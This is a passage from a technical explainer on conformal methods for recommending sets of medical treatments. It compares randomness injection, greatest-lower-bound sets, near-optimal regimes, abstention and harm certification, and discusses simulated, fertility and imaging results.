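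Even with the true labels, calibration gave sets of almost three treatments, when an ideal set would have contained two, and still left out a tenth of the optimal treatments. Since the labels were right, these errors must come from the outcome model. Randomness can't correct the model's ranking and only makes the sets long enough to include treatments ranked too low.

The average list size at r = 0.5 was about four, the minimum given by the mixture formula. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues also ran the simulation with 12,000 and 18,000 training patients, and plotted the results for values of r from 0 to 1 alongside the greatest lower bound method, which the next section covers. Larger samples can improve both models and so reduce the randomness needed, but they can't shorten the lists at r = 0.5 because the minimum there doesn't depend on sample size.

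### Choosing r by set-policy value

Nobody can compute the minimum r from real records, so the revised version suggests tuning r to maximise the set-policy value. A hospital can estimate this value, but not coverage, from its records.

In the first version's simulation, following this advice would have meant selecting r = 0, the setting with the highest uniform value and the lowest coverage. Even calibration on the true labels had a lower value, 6.99 compared with 7.17 for r = 0. Because this criterion can rank calibration on wrong labels above calibration on true ones, it isn't a good way to find the r that restores coverage.

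This isn't peculiar to one simulation. If the outcome model ranks treatments correctly, each treatment that a higher threshold adds is no better than those already in the set, and usually worse. For the dose patient, the values change like this:

| Set | Uniform value | Propensity value |
|---|---|---|
| {high} | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| {medium, high} | 6.9 | 6.93 |
| {low, medium, high} | 6.27 | 6.71 |
| All four | 5.7 | 6.44 |

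Both values are highest for the shortest list, so maximising either one leads back to a policy that names one treatment, which is what sets were supposed to replace.

Larger sets raise the value when the outcome model's top choices are bad. If the model mistakenly ranked the low dose first and the high dose second, extending the set from {low} to {low, high} would raise the uniform value from 5.0 to 6.0. A value that rises with r is therefore a useful warning that the ranking is poor, but a falling value provides little information about coverage.

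In the revised version, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues reasonably argue that coverage alone may be a poor standard because it doesn't penalise including inferior treatments. The sets at r = 0 contained the fewest inferior treatments, and a clinician who picked at random would have done best with them. A clinician who could reliably spot the best treatment on a list would have preferred r = 0.5. The choice of r therefore depends on who will use the sets, and tuning r by the uniform value assumes the least skilled user.

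If the same patients are used for calibration and for comparing several values of r, keeping the value with the best results also favours sets that happen to look better than they are. The safest remedy is to choose r on separate patients.

*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) offers a way to reuse the data. It selects among candidate sets using a random rule that depends only weakly on the data. Two numbers, η and τ, limit this dependence. One variant keeps a label if the candidate sets containing it have at least half of the total selection probability, and guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2(αe^η + τ). With α = 0.1, η = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the guarantee is only 76%. The method also requires every candidate set to have valid coverage before selection, which treatment sets with too little randomness may lack.

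Another option is to show the sets for several values of r instead of tuning it, as the revised version does for fertility patients. A treatment that stays in the set at r = 0 has a better score than one that appears only at r = 0.6. This shows clinicians a coarse version of the outcome model's ranking, without implying that any one r is right.

### How chance changes one patient's set

A patient's set depends on which past patients landed in which of the three groups, and on the random draws that replaced some of their labels. A small example shows how much the draws alone can matter. The nine calibration patients from the previous section had scores of −3.0, −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6, −0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and 1.8, and with α = 0.2 the threshold was the eighth of these. The patient with a score of −0.9 had predicted outcomes of 6.0, 5.1, 3.0 and 2.0 for treatments 1 to 4. The patient with a score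 of 1.8 had predictions of 5.0, 3.2, 4.0 and 2.0. With the same models and the same patients, the draws could turn out in any of these ways:

| Outcome of the random draws | Threshold | Set for the dose patient |
|---|---|---|
| No label changes | 0.5 | {medium, high} |
| The label with score 1.8 becomes treatment 1, with score −1.0 | −0.1 | {high} |
| Both patients' labels become treatment 4, with scores 4.0 and 3.0 | 3.0 | all four |

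The second row shows how a random draw can make a set smaller. The draw happened to replace a poor label with the label that had the best predicted outcome.

These swings mostly disappear in large samples. With 2,000 calibration patients and r = 0.1, the algorithm draws about 200 random labels, give or take 13, and the threshold hardly moves. But a treatment with a score close to the threshold can still enter or leave a patient's set when the hospital repeats the calibration. A new split can have a larger effect because the hospital also retrains both models, which changes the scores.

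Once a system has been calibrated, it always gives two patients with identical records the same set, because it uses no randomness after calibration. Some other conformal methods draw a new random number for every case. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that this removes excess coverage, making coverage exactly 1 − α. Randomness injection has the opposite purpose and raises coverage.

*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) argues that two patients with identical health parameters should not get different lists of possible diagnoses. It proposes computing the random number from the input image, so that the same image always gives the same set. The revised paper's experiments use a fixed random seed, which does something similar for treatment sets. This makes the results reproducible, but a different seed might have given some patients different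 sets.

Combining the sets from many random splits makes the final set depend less on any one split. *Multi Split Conformal Prediction* (2021) notes that the result of split conformal prediction can depend strongly on the split, and proposes keeping the values that appear in a large enough share of the sets. *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested a version with 30 splits, in which each split uses an error rate of α/2 and the final set keeps the values that appear in a majority of the sets. If the high dose appeared in all 30 sets, the medium dose in 27, the low dose in 11 and the very high dose in 2, the final set would be {medium, high}.

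The vote leaves out the true label only if at least half of the sets miss it. When each set misses with probability α/2, this happens with probability at most α, by Markov's inequality. Voting makes a set less dependent on chance, but it doesn't correct labels that look too good. If such labels reduced each set's coverage of the optimal treatment to 81%, as Policy B did, the vote would guarantee only 62%.

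A hospital could also remove the random draws without voting. It could count each calibration patient's estimated label with weight 1 − r and each of the K treatments with weight r/K, then take the threshold from the weighted scores. This targets the same mixture, but the exact ranking argument no longer applies and the method relies on a large calibration sample. The split into three groups would still be random.

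## Other ways to hedge a treatment recommendation

Conformal policy learning applies the same threshold to every patient, however many similar patients the records include. Other methods build the set from the strength of the evidence on each treatment, or from a margin that clinicians consider acceptable. Still others use uncertainty to choose one action or none.

### The greatest lower bound method

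The second method that Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues propose starts from a confidence interval for each treatment's average outcome among patients like the one at hand. It finds the highest lower end among these intervals and keeps every treatment whose upper end reaches it. Suppose the intervals for one patient are as follows:

| Treatment | Interval | Midpoint | Upper end reaches 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
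| 1 | [6, 8] | 7.0 | Yes |
| 2 | [5.5, 7.5] | 6.5 | Yes |
| 3 | [3, 5] | 4.0 | No |
| 4 | [4, 6.2] | 5.1 | Yes |

Treatment 1 is the benchmark because its interval has the highest lower end, 6. The set is {1, 2, 4}. Treatment 3 is excluded because the upper end of its interval is below 6.

Treatment 4 stays in the set even though its midpoint is 1.9 below that of treatment 1. If more records narrowed its interval to [4.8, 5.4], it would drop out. A treatment is therefore in this set when the data haven't ruled it out as the best. The set is never empty, because the benchmark always meets the cutoff set by its own lower end.

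The revised paper proves conditional coverage of at least 1 − α, where the probability is over the records the hospital might have collected. The proof assumes that each end of an interval is wrong with probability at most α/2. For a given kind of patient, let a* be an optimal treatment and b the benchmark.

1. The lower end for b is above b's true average with probability at most α/2.
2. The upper end for a* is below a*'s true average with probability at most α/2.
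3. With probability at least 1 − α, neither error occurs.
4. In that case, lower end of b ≤ true average of b ≤ true average of a* ≤ upper end of a*. The middle inequality holds because a* is optimal.
5. The upper end of a* therefore reaches the benchmark's lower end, and a* is in the set.

If two treatments are tied for best, the argument applies to each of them separately. Strict coverage requires both to be in the set. For that, three interval ends have to be right instead of two, so the guarantee is only 1 − 3α/2, or 85% at α = 0.1.

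The rule is conservative about dropping treatments. If the two estimates are independent with equal standard errors and α = 0.1, the rule drops a treatment only when that treatment's estimate is about 3.3 standard errors below the benchmark's, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01 for the difference. The set can thus include treatments that are significantly worse than the benchmark at the 5% level. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee sometimes makes the sets larger.

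### Picking the benchmark and finding valid intervals

Step 1 of the proof uses an error probability of α/2, which applies to a treatment chosen in advance. But the benchmark is whichever treatment has the highest lower end, and a lower end that is too high by chance is more likely to be the highest. If four treatments are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest of the four lower ends is above the true average with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, rather than 5%.

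Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues therefore note that the benchmark may have to come from separate data. A hospital could choose the benchmark using half of the records and compute the intervals from the other half, so that chance errors in the second half don't influence the choice.

If the hospital uses the same data for both, the proof has to allow for an error in any treatment's interval. By the same reasoning as above, the guaranteed coverage for K treatments is then 1 − Kα/2. At α = 0.1, that is 80% for four treatments and 50% for ten. With two treatments it is still 90%, so the hospital doesn't need separate data.

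Splitting the records widens the intervals, and the first half may yield a poor benchmark. If the benchmark in the example were treatment 4, the cutoff would be 4 instead of 6, and all four treatments would stay in the set.

Finding valid intervals is harder. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues describe established methods as scarce. They mention generalized linear models that have the right form, and random forests with the infinitesimal jackknife, which estimates how much a forest's prediction would vary with different training data.

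A confidence interval usually measures random error and not bias. Suppose that 60% of a certain kind of patient recover on a drug, but a straight-line model's estimate for them converges to 50% because a straight line can't represent the true relationship. With 200 records, the interval might be 38% to 62%, which includes the true rate. With 20,000 records, it would be about 49% to 51% and would almost certainly exclude the true rate. Unmeasured confounding causes the same problem however good the model is, because the interval is then built around the wrong quantity.

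The greatest lower bound method needs a range for an average outcome, but ordinary conformal prediction gives a range for one patient's outcome. If the outcome is recovery or no recovery, that range would include both for most patients.

### Treatments close to the best

With a hundred times as much data, the intervals in the example would be a tenth as wide, and if their midpoints stayed the same, only treatment 1 would remain. A clinician might still want to hear about treatment 2, whose average outcome is only 7% lower.

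Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Near-optimal Individualized Treatment Recommendations*, define the set by closeness to the best treatment. They assume that smaller outcomes are better and keep treatment j if

μ(x, j) / μ_best(x) ≤ c,

where μ_best(x) is the smallest expected outcome for the patient and c is at least 1. With expected outcomes of 10, 11.5 and 13 and c = 1.2, the first two treatments stay and the third drops out. With c = 1, only the optimal treatments stay.

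The constant c is a clinical judgement about how much loss is negligible. Meng and colleagues stress that analysts should choose it together with physicians and not treat it as a tuning parameter. They also suggest showing patients the lists for two or three values of c, provided someone explains the possible loss.

A conformal set with a threshold of zero or more has nearly the same form, but its margin comes from calibration, and nobody has judged whether a loss of that size is acceptable.

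Meng and colleagues applied their method to records of 1,139 people with type 2 diabetes who had received one of four treatments. The outcome was the change in haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar that successful treatment lowers. They used ten patient characteristics, including age, body mass index and baseline A1c.

A ratio of changes would make no sense when changes can be negative, so they subtracted the change predicted from the patient's characteristics, divided by five and took the exponential. With c = 1.2, a treatment then stays in the recommended set if its expected change is within 5 × ln 1.2, or about 0.9, of the best. Dividing by 2.5 would have reduced that margin to about 0.46, so the value of c means little unless the divisor is also given.

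They trained the method on 70% of the patients and computed recommendations for the rest:

| Recommendation | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Regimen with short-acting insulin | 55% |
| GLP-1 receptor agonist | 8% |
| Long-acting insulin | 7% |
| Short-acting insulin or GLP-1 | 24% |
| Short-acting or long-acting insulin | 5% |
| Long-acting insulin or GLP-1 | 1% |

The method recommended a single treatment to 70% of patients and gave the other 30% two options. It never recommended the fourth treatment, intermediate-acting insulin. Among patients with a body mass index below 30, it tended to recommend long-acting insulin to younger people and GLP-1 drugs to older ones.

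Here, a treatment belongs in the set if its estimated outcome is close enough to the best estimate. Meng and colleagues prove that the training objective approaches its best achievable value as data accumulate, but they give no probability that a particular patient's set is right. The estimates can be poor. In a simulation with 1,000 training patients, three treatments and c = 1.2, 70% of patients had only one near-optimal treatment, with an average outcome of 1.92. For these patients, the worst treatment in the set averaged 3.07 when the researchers compared regression estimates of each treatment's outcome. It averaged 2.36 with their preferred method, which directly estimates the boundaries between recommendations.

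### Competing outcomes

A set may also include several treatments because each does better on a different outcome. *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2014) develops such sets in the setting of schizophrenia. If one antipsychotic controls symptoms better and another causes less weight gain, the clinician receives both. If one drug controls symptoms better and causes no more weight gain, the set excludes the other.

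The set here reflects a conflict between goals rather than a lack of evidence. Even a perfect trial of unlimited size would leave both antipsychotics in the set, because trial data can't determine how much weight gain a given relief of symptoms is worth, so the patient and clinician make that choice.

A dynamic treatment regime is a series of decision rules, one for each point at which treatment may change. Recommending sets of treatments complicates this, because the value of a first drug depends on what the clinician chooses later. If ten kinds of patients each have two options at the second decision, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 second-stage policies consistent with those options. Laber and colleagues had to solve this enumeration problem to build sets for the earlier decisions. Meng and colleagues point out that this approach applies only to two competing outcomes and relies on regression models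 that may be wrong.

### Repeated decisions

Tang and colleagues build sets of near-optimal treatments for decisions that recur every few hours. They measure closeness to the optimum as a proportion of the best achievable value, because a fixed allowance permits a larger relative loss for sicker patients. An allowance of ten percentage points, for example, would let a fairly healthy patient's chance of survival fall from 95% to 85%, and a very sick patient's from 20% to 10%. A proportional allowance of 10% would let the sick patient's chance fall only to 18%. The threshold in conformal policy learning is a fixed allowance, so the same concern applies to it.

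There are two ways to allow for poor choices later. Suppose the only reward comes at the end, the best achievable value is 100, and the margin ζ is 10%, so every permitted course of treatment must be worth at least 90. One option available now is worth 97 if all later choices are perfect.

A conservative rule assumes that later choices lose the full 10%, so it values the option at 97 × 0.9 = 87.3 and rejects it. It would reject any option short of the exact optimum. Tang and colleagues propose a "near-greedy" rule that instead uses the loss from the worst treatment actually in the later sets. If that treatment loses only 2%, the option is worth 97 × 0.98, or about 95, and the rule keeps it.

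The proof that such sets exist and meet the margin assumes that rewards are never negative and that a patient never returns to an earlier state. The method was applied to sepsis, with 750 possible health states and a choice every four hours among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs. Patients with sepsis can improve and then relapse into an earlier state, so the proof doesn't cover this application. Where the guarantee holds, a clinician can choose any treatment in the set, and any listed treatment afterwards, without falling below the margin. The guarantee also depends on accurate value estimates, since the sets make no allowance for statistical error.

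### Testing for individual harm

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, September 2026) uses the name "conformal policy learning" for a different kind of method. The method decides whether to treat a patient or leave the patient on a control option, rather than returning a set of treatments, and is designed to limit how many people the treatment harms.

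The method covers one treatment, one control and a yes-or-no outcome. Harm, written Y(1) < Y(0), means the patient would do well on control and badly on treatment. Average outcomes can hide this harm. In an example from the paper, an intervention benefits 60% of a group and harms 40% by the same amount, so a policy that maximises the average outcome would treat everybody.

Jin and Egami compute a p-value for each new patient, where a small p-value is evidence that the treatment wouldn't harm that person. The rule is to treat if p ≤ α. They construct the p-values so that

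P(the treatment would harm the patient and p ≤ α) ≤ α.

The rule treats only patients with p ≤ α, so the probability that it harms a new patient is at most α. With α = 0.05, the expected number harmed among 1,000 new patients is at most 50.

No record shows harm directly, but some records rule it out. The treatment didn't harm a treated patient who did well, and it wouldn't have harmed an untreated patient who did badly. Jin and Egami replace the unseen harm label with an observable stand-in, calibrating with whichever arm makes it sharper. If 90% of a group do well on control and 95% do well on treatment, the control arm shows only that the treatment harms at most 90% of them, while the treatment arm shows that it harms at most 5%.

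The invented clinic shows how this goal can conflict with choosing an optimal treatment. Suppose drug 1 is the control and drug 3 the treatment. Drug 3 is optimal for older patients, but the 30% of them who would recover on drug 1 might all not recover on drug 3. Older patients are half of the clinic's patients, so moving all of them to drug 3 could harm up to 15% of all patients. With α = 0.1, a rule that guards against this possibility can move at most two thirds of the older patients.

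The guarantee also limits harm as a share of all patients, rather than of treated patients. If α = 0.1 and the rule treats a tenth of patients, the guarantee would allow all of them to be harmed. Jin and Egami note that a hospital could satisfy it trivially by treating a random tenth of its patients. They show that their rule does much better when the outcome models are accurate. In large samples, it then achieves the best average outcome possible for any rule that satisfies the guarantee no matter how the two potential outcomes are related.

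In a randomised experiment, the safety guarantee holds for any sample size and any outcome model, provided that new patients come from the same population. With observational records, it holds only approximately, in large samples. It also assumes that there is no unmeasured confounding and that either the model of treatment assignment or the model of outcomes is correct. In simulations of both settings, the method controlled the harm rate while treating many patients. Jin and Egami also applied it to an experiment in which conversations with an AI system were meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and it again controlled the harm rate tightly. In all these cases, the algorithm makes the final choice.

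### Planning for the worst likely outcome

The cautious doctor described earlier, who prepares for the worst diagnosis in a set, is following the max-min rule. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for this rule. Each patient gets a "utility certificate", which is a level of benefit, and at least a fraction 1 − α of patients receive their certified level or more. The paper's proof that the rule is optimal, which Hullman and colleagues cite, assumes that α is below 0.5 and that the decision-maker knows only the set.

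They also design the sets to make the certificates as high as possible. Suppose a model gives diagnoses A, B and C probabilities of 84%, 8% and 8%, and that α = 0.1, so a set needs a probability of at least 90%. One drug has a benefit of 9 for A, 8 for B and 1 for C, and another has a benefit of 5 for all three. The sets {A, B} and {A, C} both have a probability of 92%. With {A, B}, the max-min rule picks the first drug and certifies a benefit of 8. With {A, C}, it picks the second drug and certifies a benefit of only 5. A method that maximises the certificate therefore chooses {A, B}.

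It leaves out C because the chosen drug works badly for C. This is reasonable for someone who cares only about the guarantee for 90% of patients, but most doctors would object if C were fatal without the second drug. Wang and Dobriban address this objection by adding a penalty for losses outside the set. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendation systems, the method from Kiyani and colleagues achieved higher utility than earlier conformal methods at each level of risk.

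Their guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, that the labels are known, and that the action doesn't change the label. The last assumption suits diagnosis, since prescribing a cream doesn't affect whether a lesion is melanoma, but not treatment, where the outcome depends on the drug. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (July 2026) extends the approach by giving each treatment its own range of likely outcomes.

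Even if each drug's range has 90% coverage, the range for the drug chosen by the max-min rule can have lower coverage. Suppose that among 100 patients, drug 1's range is too optimistic for ten and drug 2's is too optimistic for another ten. The max-min rule picks the drug with the better worst case, so it may pick the over-optimistic range all 20 times. The range for the chosen drug is then right for only 80 patients. The benchmark in the greatest lower bound method has the same selection problem.

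The paper's remedy is "policy-coupled coverage", which requires the range for the treatment the rule picks to contain the patient's actual outcome with probability at least 1 − α. This requirement is somewhat circular, because the ranges determine which treatment the rule picks, which in turn determines which ranges must be right. A two-stage conformal procedure resolves this and guarantees coverage in finite samples. In simulations and an email-marketing experiment, it led to better outcomes than existing methods while maintaining coverage. Medical records show each patient's outcome under only one treatment, so applying the procedure to them would also require the usual causal assumptions.

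Here too, the rule chooses the treatment, and the guarantee covers only that choice. A clinician who uses the ranges to choose a different drug from the one recommended has no assurance that the other drug's range is right. Only a stricter condition, coverage under every possible policy, would protect clinicians who follow a different rule.

### Abstaining where good policies disagree

In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a policy may decline to recommend a treatment, in which case it receives the expected value of a random guess plus a small bonus. Suppose two treatments have expected outcomes of 7.0 and 6.8, and the bonus is 0.15. Abstaining scores 6.9 + 0.15 = 7.05, which is more than the 7.0 for recommending the better treatment. If the second treatment's expected outcome were 5.0, abstaining would score only 6.15, and recommending the better treatment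 would score higher.

With two treatments, abstaining is therefore ideal whenever the gap between them is less than twice the bonus. This rule gives the near-optimal set again, with a fixed margin, which is 0.3 in the example. The bonus plays the same role as c does for Meng and colleagues, and somebody has to choose its size.

Because the true gaps are unknown, the algorithm first collects policies whose estimated values are close to the best. Patients for whom these policies recommend different treatments become candidates for abstention. This uses the conflict between methods that Bouvier and colleagues documented as information about when to abstain.

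Sawarni and colleagues guarantee a small regret, which is the gap in value between the learned policy and the best available policy. When the probabilities of past treatment are known, as in a randomised trial, the regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for n patients. Policy learning without abstention typically achieves only 1/√n. For 10,000 patients, ignoring constants, these rates give regrets of 0.0001 and 0.01. Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, because the bonus for abstaining means the policy doesn't have to get close calls right. Sawarni and colleagues also extend the result to unknown treatment probabilities, using a doubly robust estimate.

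When the policy abstains, someone else decides, and the guarantee counts their decisions as a random guess plus the bonus, however well they actually do. If a hospital's clinicians beat random guessing by less than the bonus, the hospital would get less than the stated value. Sawarni and colleagues also connect abstention to improving on an existing policy with high probability, and they test their theory in synthetic experiments.

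### Certifying, reporting or refusing

A guarantee on the average or on coverage may hide rare but serious errors. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, November 2026) addresses this problem for medical images. Before calibration, users list the severe diagnoses and the actions that would be harmful in those cases, such as routine follow-up for melanoma. They also set a budget, the highest acceptable share of severe cases that receive a harmful action.

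The method works with the probabilities of an existing classifier and three separate groups of labelled images.

1. It uses the first group to construct a list of candidate policies. Each policy turns an image into a set of possible diagnoses and an action. The construction follows Wang and Dobriban's rule but adds a penalty for harmful actions on images that look severe.
2. It uses the second group to test whether each policy's sets contain the true diagnosis often enough, here 95% of the time.
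3. It uses the severe cases in the third group to test whether each policy stays within the harm budget.
4. If any policies pass both tests, it certifies the one with the lowest average loss. Otherwise, it reports a fallback policy and labels the results as descriptive. It refuses any claim about a subgroup that fails its own test.

The probability that all certified harm claims are true is at least 95% over the random draw of calibration data. This requires that the calibration cases of each disease are drawn independently from the same population as future cases of that disease. The certificate also applies only to the mix of diseases in the calibration data, so Li and Yu call for a new assessment if that mix or the workflow changes.

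On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, the penalty reduced harmful actions from 4.68% of severe cases to 0.54%. The average loss, which also counts unnecessary caution, rose from 0.39 to 1.18. Always taking the safest action would have produced an average loss of 2.94. On photographs of skin lesions, harmful actions fell from 1.84% to 0.66%. On retinal photographs, there were no harmful actions with or without the penalty.

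A low error rate in the test images was often not enough for a certificate:

| | COVID-19 X-rays | Skin lesions | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases available for the harm test | 366 | 344 | 65 |
| Cases needed at a 5% budget, with no errors | 242 | 199 | 180 |
| Cases needed at a 1% budget, with no errors | 1,233 | 1,015 | 918 |
| Result at 5% | Certified | Certified | Reported |
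| Result at 1% | Reported | Reported | Reported |

The required numbers of cases are high partly because the method tests many policies at once and must allow for the chance that some pass by luck. For the X-rays, testing a single policy would reduce the requirement at 1% from 1,233 cases to 459, which is still more than the 366 available.

The problem is clearest for squamous-cell carcinoma, a less common skin cancer. The harm test had 42 cases and no errors, but the upper bound on the error rate was 21.6%, so the claim failed even at a 5% budget. This was partly due to the correction for multiple tests, but the sample was also too small. Even with one policy and one test at the 95% level, 42 cases without an error would give an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/42), or about 7%. Getting below 5% would take at least 59 cases without an error.

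The sets were often large, averaging 6.2 of eight possible diagnoses for skin lesions and 4.4 of five grades for retinal photographs. Their main use is to choose the action. When Li and Yu added the option of referring a case to someone else and set a low enough penalty for it, the selected policy referred every X-ray, which amounts to full deferral.

In these experiments, the policy chose the action and no clinician used the system. Five clinicians helped to specify the actions, costs and budgets, but nobody has validated the costs. The study also compared modelled actions with known diagnoses rather than with patients' outcomes. Li and Yu propose to run the system silently in a hospital before any clinician sees its recommendations.

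The certificates rely on a reference diagnosis for every image, so the same tests couldn't certify that treatment sets contain an optimal treatment.

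## Results on simulated, fertility and trauma patients

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues tested their methods on simulated patients and on records of fertility and trauma patients. Only the simulations can show whether the sets contain an optimal treatment.

### Simulated patients with tied treatments

The revised paper has two simulations, each with four treatments. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues trained on 10,000 patients and tested on 5,000, with α = 0.1, and repeated the procedure on 30 bootstrap replicates (data sets redrawn at random from the original). In the first simulation, treatments 1 and 2 are both optimal for about 65% of patients, and treatment 3 is the only optimal one for the rest.

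They tried several labelling policies. The table shows a strong one, a causal forest that averages many decision trees, and a weak one, which relies on a simple linear model:

| Method | Coverage | Strict coverage | Average size | Uniform value | Propensity value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong policy alone | 0.96 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Sets from the strong policy, r = 0 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 1.49 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
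| Sets from the strong policy, r = 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.63 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Weak policy alone | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Sets from the weak policy, r = 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.45 | 1.24 | 1.50 |

The strong policy already recommended an optimal treatment for 96% of patients, so the sets could add little coverage. They added information about ties instead. A policy that recommends one treatment can't list every optimal treatment for a patient who has two, so its strict coverage is at most 35% here. The sets raised strict coverage to 82%, and to 93% with a little randomness. Perfect sets would contain 1.65 treatments on average, and the sets at r = 0.1 contained 1.63. The value barely changed, because a clinician loses nothing by picking either of two tied treatments.

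Tied treatments often appear together in the sets because the labelling policy and the outcome model often break ties differently. As a rough calculation, suppose each model breaks ties at random. The label then differs from the outcome model's top choice for half of the tied patients, or about 32% of all patients. The threshold must exclude 10% of all labels. If all the excluded labels come from this 32%, about 31% of these patients' labels are excluded, and about 69% of tied patients get both treatments. The actual figure was 72%.

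With r = 0.1, about 6% of all labels are random draws of an inferior treatment. These labels have high scores and make up more than half of the 10% that the threshold excludes. The remaining 4% or so come from tied patients, so about 87% of tied patients should have both treatments in their recommended set. The simulation gave 89%.

The weak policy's figures are those of a policy that gives every patient treatment 3, which is wrong for 65% of them. The threshold has to be very high for 90% of these labels to pass. The resulting sets had perfect coverage, but this is of little use because they contained 3.45 of the four treatments on average, almost as many as the 3.6 that purely random labels would give.

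The conformal procedure improved on the weak policy's value, as Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues point out. But the finished system ranks treatments with the outcome model and uses the labels only to set the threshold. If the outcome model was the same throughout, as the algorithm's description suggests, a lower threshold would have raised the uniform value from 1.24 to 2.28. A hospital with a policy this weak would do better to replace it than to calibrate on it, and could recognise the problem by estimating the policy's value from its records.

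### A second simulation

The second simulation divides patients into four equal groups, according to whether each of two characteristics is positive or negative. The optimal treatments are {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1} and {3}, and treatment 4 is never optimal. Averaging the paper's exact-match rates over the four groups gives the fourth column here:

| Method | Coverage | Strict coverage | Exact match | Average size | Uniform value |
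|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong policy alone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.52 |
| Conformal sets, strong policy, r = 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 2.51 |
| Conformal sets, strong policy, r = 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.51 | 2.49 |
| Conformal sets, weak policy, r = 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 3.41 | 1.40 |
| Greatest lower bound, forest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 2.15 | 1.99 |
| Greatest lower bound, linear model | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 2.08 | 1.91 |

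With r = 0.15, the conformal sets exactly matched the optimal treatments for 94% of patients, and their average size was almost the ideal 1.5.

That value of r happens to suit this population. Randomness helps most when random draws of inferior treatments make up a share α of all labels, because they then account for all the labels that the threshold has to exclude. If perfect sets would contain s of the K treatments on average, a random draw is inferior with probability 1 − s/K, so the best r is about

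α / (1 − s/K).

This is 0.17 in the first simulation and 0.16 in the second. At r = 0.2, the sets in the second simulation would contain at least two treatments on average, so they would have to include inferior ones. A hospital can't use the formula because it doesn't know s.

The greatest lower bound method did worse. Its forest version included every optimal treatment for nearly every patient, but it added an average of 0.65 inferior treatments to each set. A clinician who picked at random from these sets would do about half a point worse than one who picked at random from the conformal sets. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues think the linear version did badly because a linear model can't capture the pattern. Treatment 2, for example, works only when the two characteristics are both positive or both negative, so its benefit doesn't rise or fall steadily with either one alone.

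In the first simulation, the linear version did about as well as the conformal sets, with 97% coverage, 92% strict coverage and a uniform value of 2.27. The forest version did poorly, with a uniform value of 1.51. The method's performance depends heavily on the model used to build its intervals, and neither model did better in both simulations.

Results were mixed for labelling policies of middling quality. In the second simulation, one such policy had a value of 2.18 on its own. The sets built from it had a uniform value of 2.13 and a propensity value of 2.26, so whether they improved on the policy depends on how the clinician chooses from them.

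Combining the advice of eleven policies was more promising. The combined policy had 87% coverage by itself, and its sets had 100% coverage and 100% strict coverage without any added randomness. The sets contained 1.80 treatments on average and had a slightly higher value than the combined policy. The first version of the paper suggests that this is because the worse policies in the mixture affect the labels much as random draws do.

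These simulated patients are much easier to treat than real ones. In the second simulation, an optimal treatment beats every inferior one by two or three points, while the random variation in each patient's outcome has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Treatments are either tied or far apart, so a wide range of thresholds would separate them correctly. The simulation has no patients like the one in the dose example, whose expected outcomes on two of the doses are 7.0 and 6.8.

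The simulated records are also unusually good, because past doctors gave every treatment to at least 15% of every kind of patient and the data include everything that affected their choices. Neither simulation tests the methods with small differences, rarely used treatments or unmeasured confounding.

### Hormone doses in fertility treatment

In the fertility application, the clinician chooses between doses of a drug and has an obvious reason not to pick the one with the best measured outcome. Patients undergoing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) take gonadotropins, hormones that make several ovarian follicles (small sacs that can each contain an egg) grow at once. Doctors then collect the eggs and fertilise them in a laboratory.

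The records cover 18,538 cycles of ovarian stimulation at several centres, with 16 patient characteristics and six dose levels. The outcome to maximise is the number of follicles. The records also include the level of estradiol, a hormone that signals a risk of complications when high.

At α = 0.1, the sets get smaller as r falls from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0, and the extreme doses drop out, leaving doses that are close together. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues consider this clinically sensible. The pattern is mildly reassuring because the margin score doesn't use the order of the doses, but any outcome model that varies smoothly with dose would produce it too.

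The sets at the higher settings of r are large whatever the records contain, because their minimum average size is K(1 − α/r). That minimum is four of the six doses at r = 0.3 and five at r = 0.6, so at r = 0.6 a clinician would typically learn only that one dose is ruled out. The greatest lower bound method was even less selective in the first version of the paper, where it often recommended all six doses.

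Always taking the lowest dose in the set gave slightly fewer follicles than picking at random but kept estradiol lower. In the June 2026 slides, average yields fall between roughly 9 and 10.5 follicles, and average estradiol between roughly 1,800 and 2,000, across all methods and ways of choosing.

Larger sets are more likely to include a low dose for the lowest-dose rule to select. In the first version, the labelling policy by itself led to the highest estradiol of all, because it optimized only for follicles. With a single recommendation, the clinician could not have traded some yield for safety.

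### Why estradiol matters

Cells in the follicles produce estradiol, so its level reflects how strongly the ovaries are responding. *The Trigger in IVF Cycles* links levels above 3,000 to 4,000 picograms per millilitre to a higher risk of ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome. *Ovarian Hyperstimulation Syndrome (OHSS)* explains that the ovaries of women with the syndrome release too much VEGF, a growth factor that makes nearby capillaries leak. Estimates of the rate of moderate or severe cases range from about 0.2% to 9%, according to *Development and validation of a gonadotropin dose selection model*, and the syndrome kills an estimated 0.2 to 3 of every 100,000 women who undergo stimulation.

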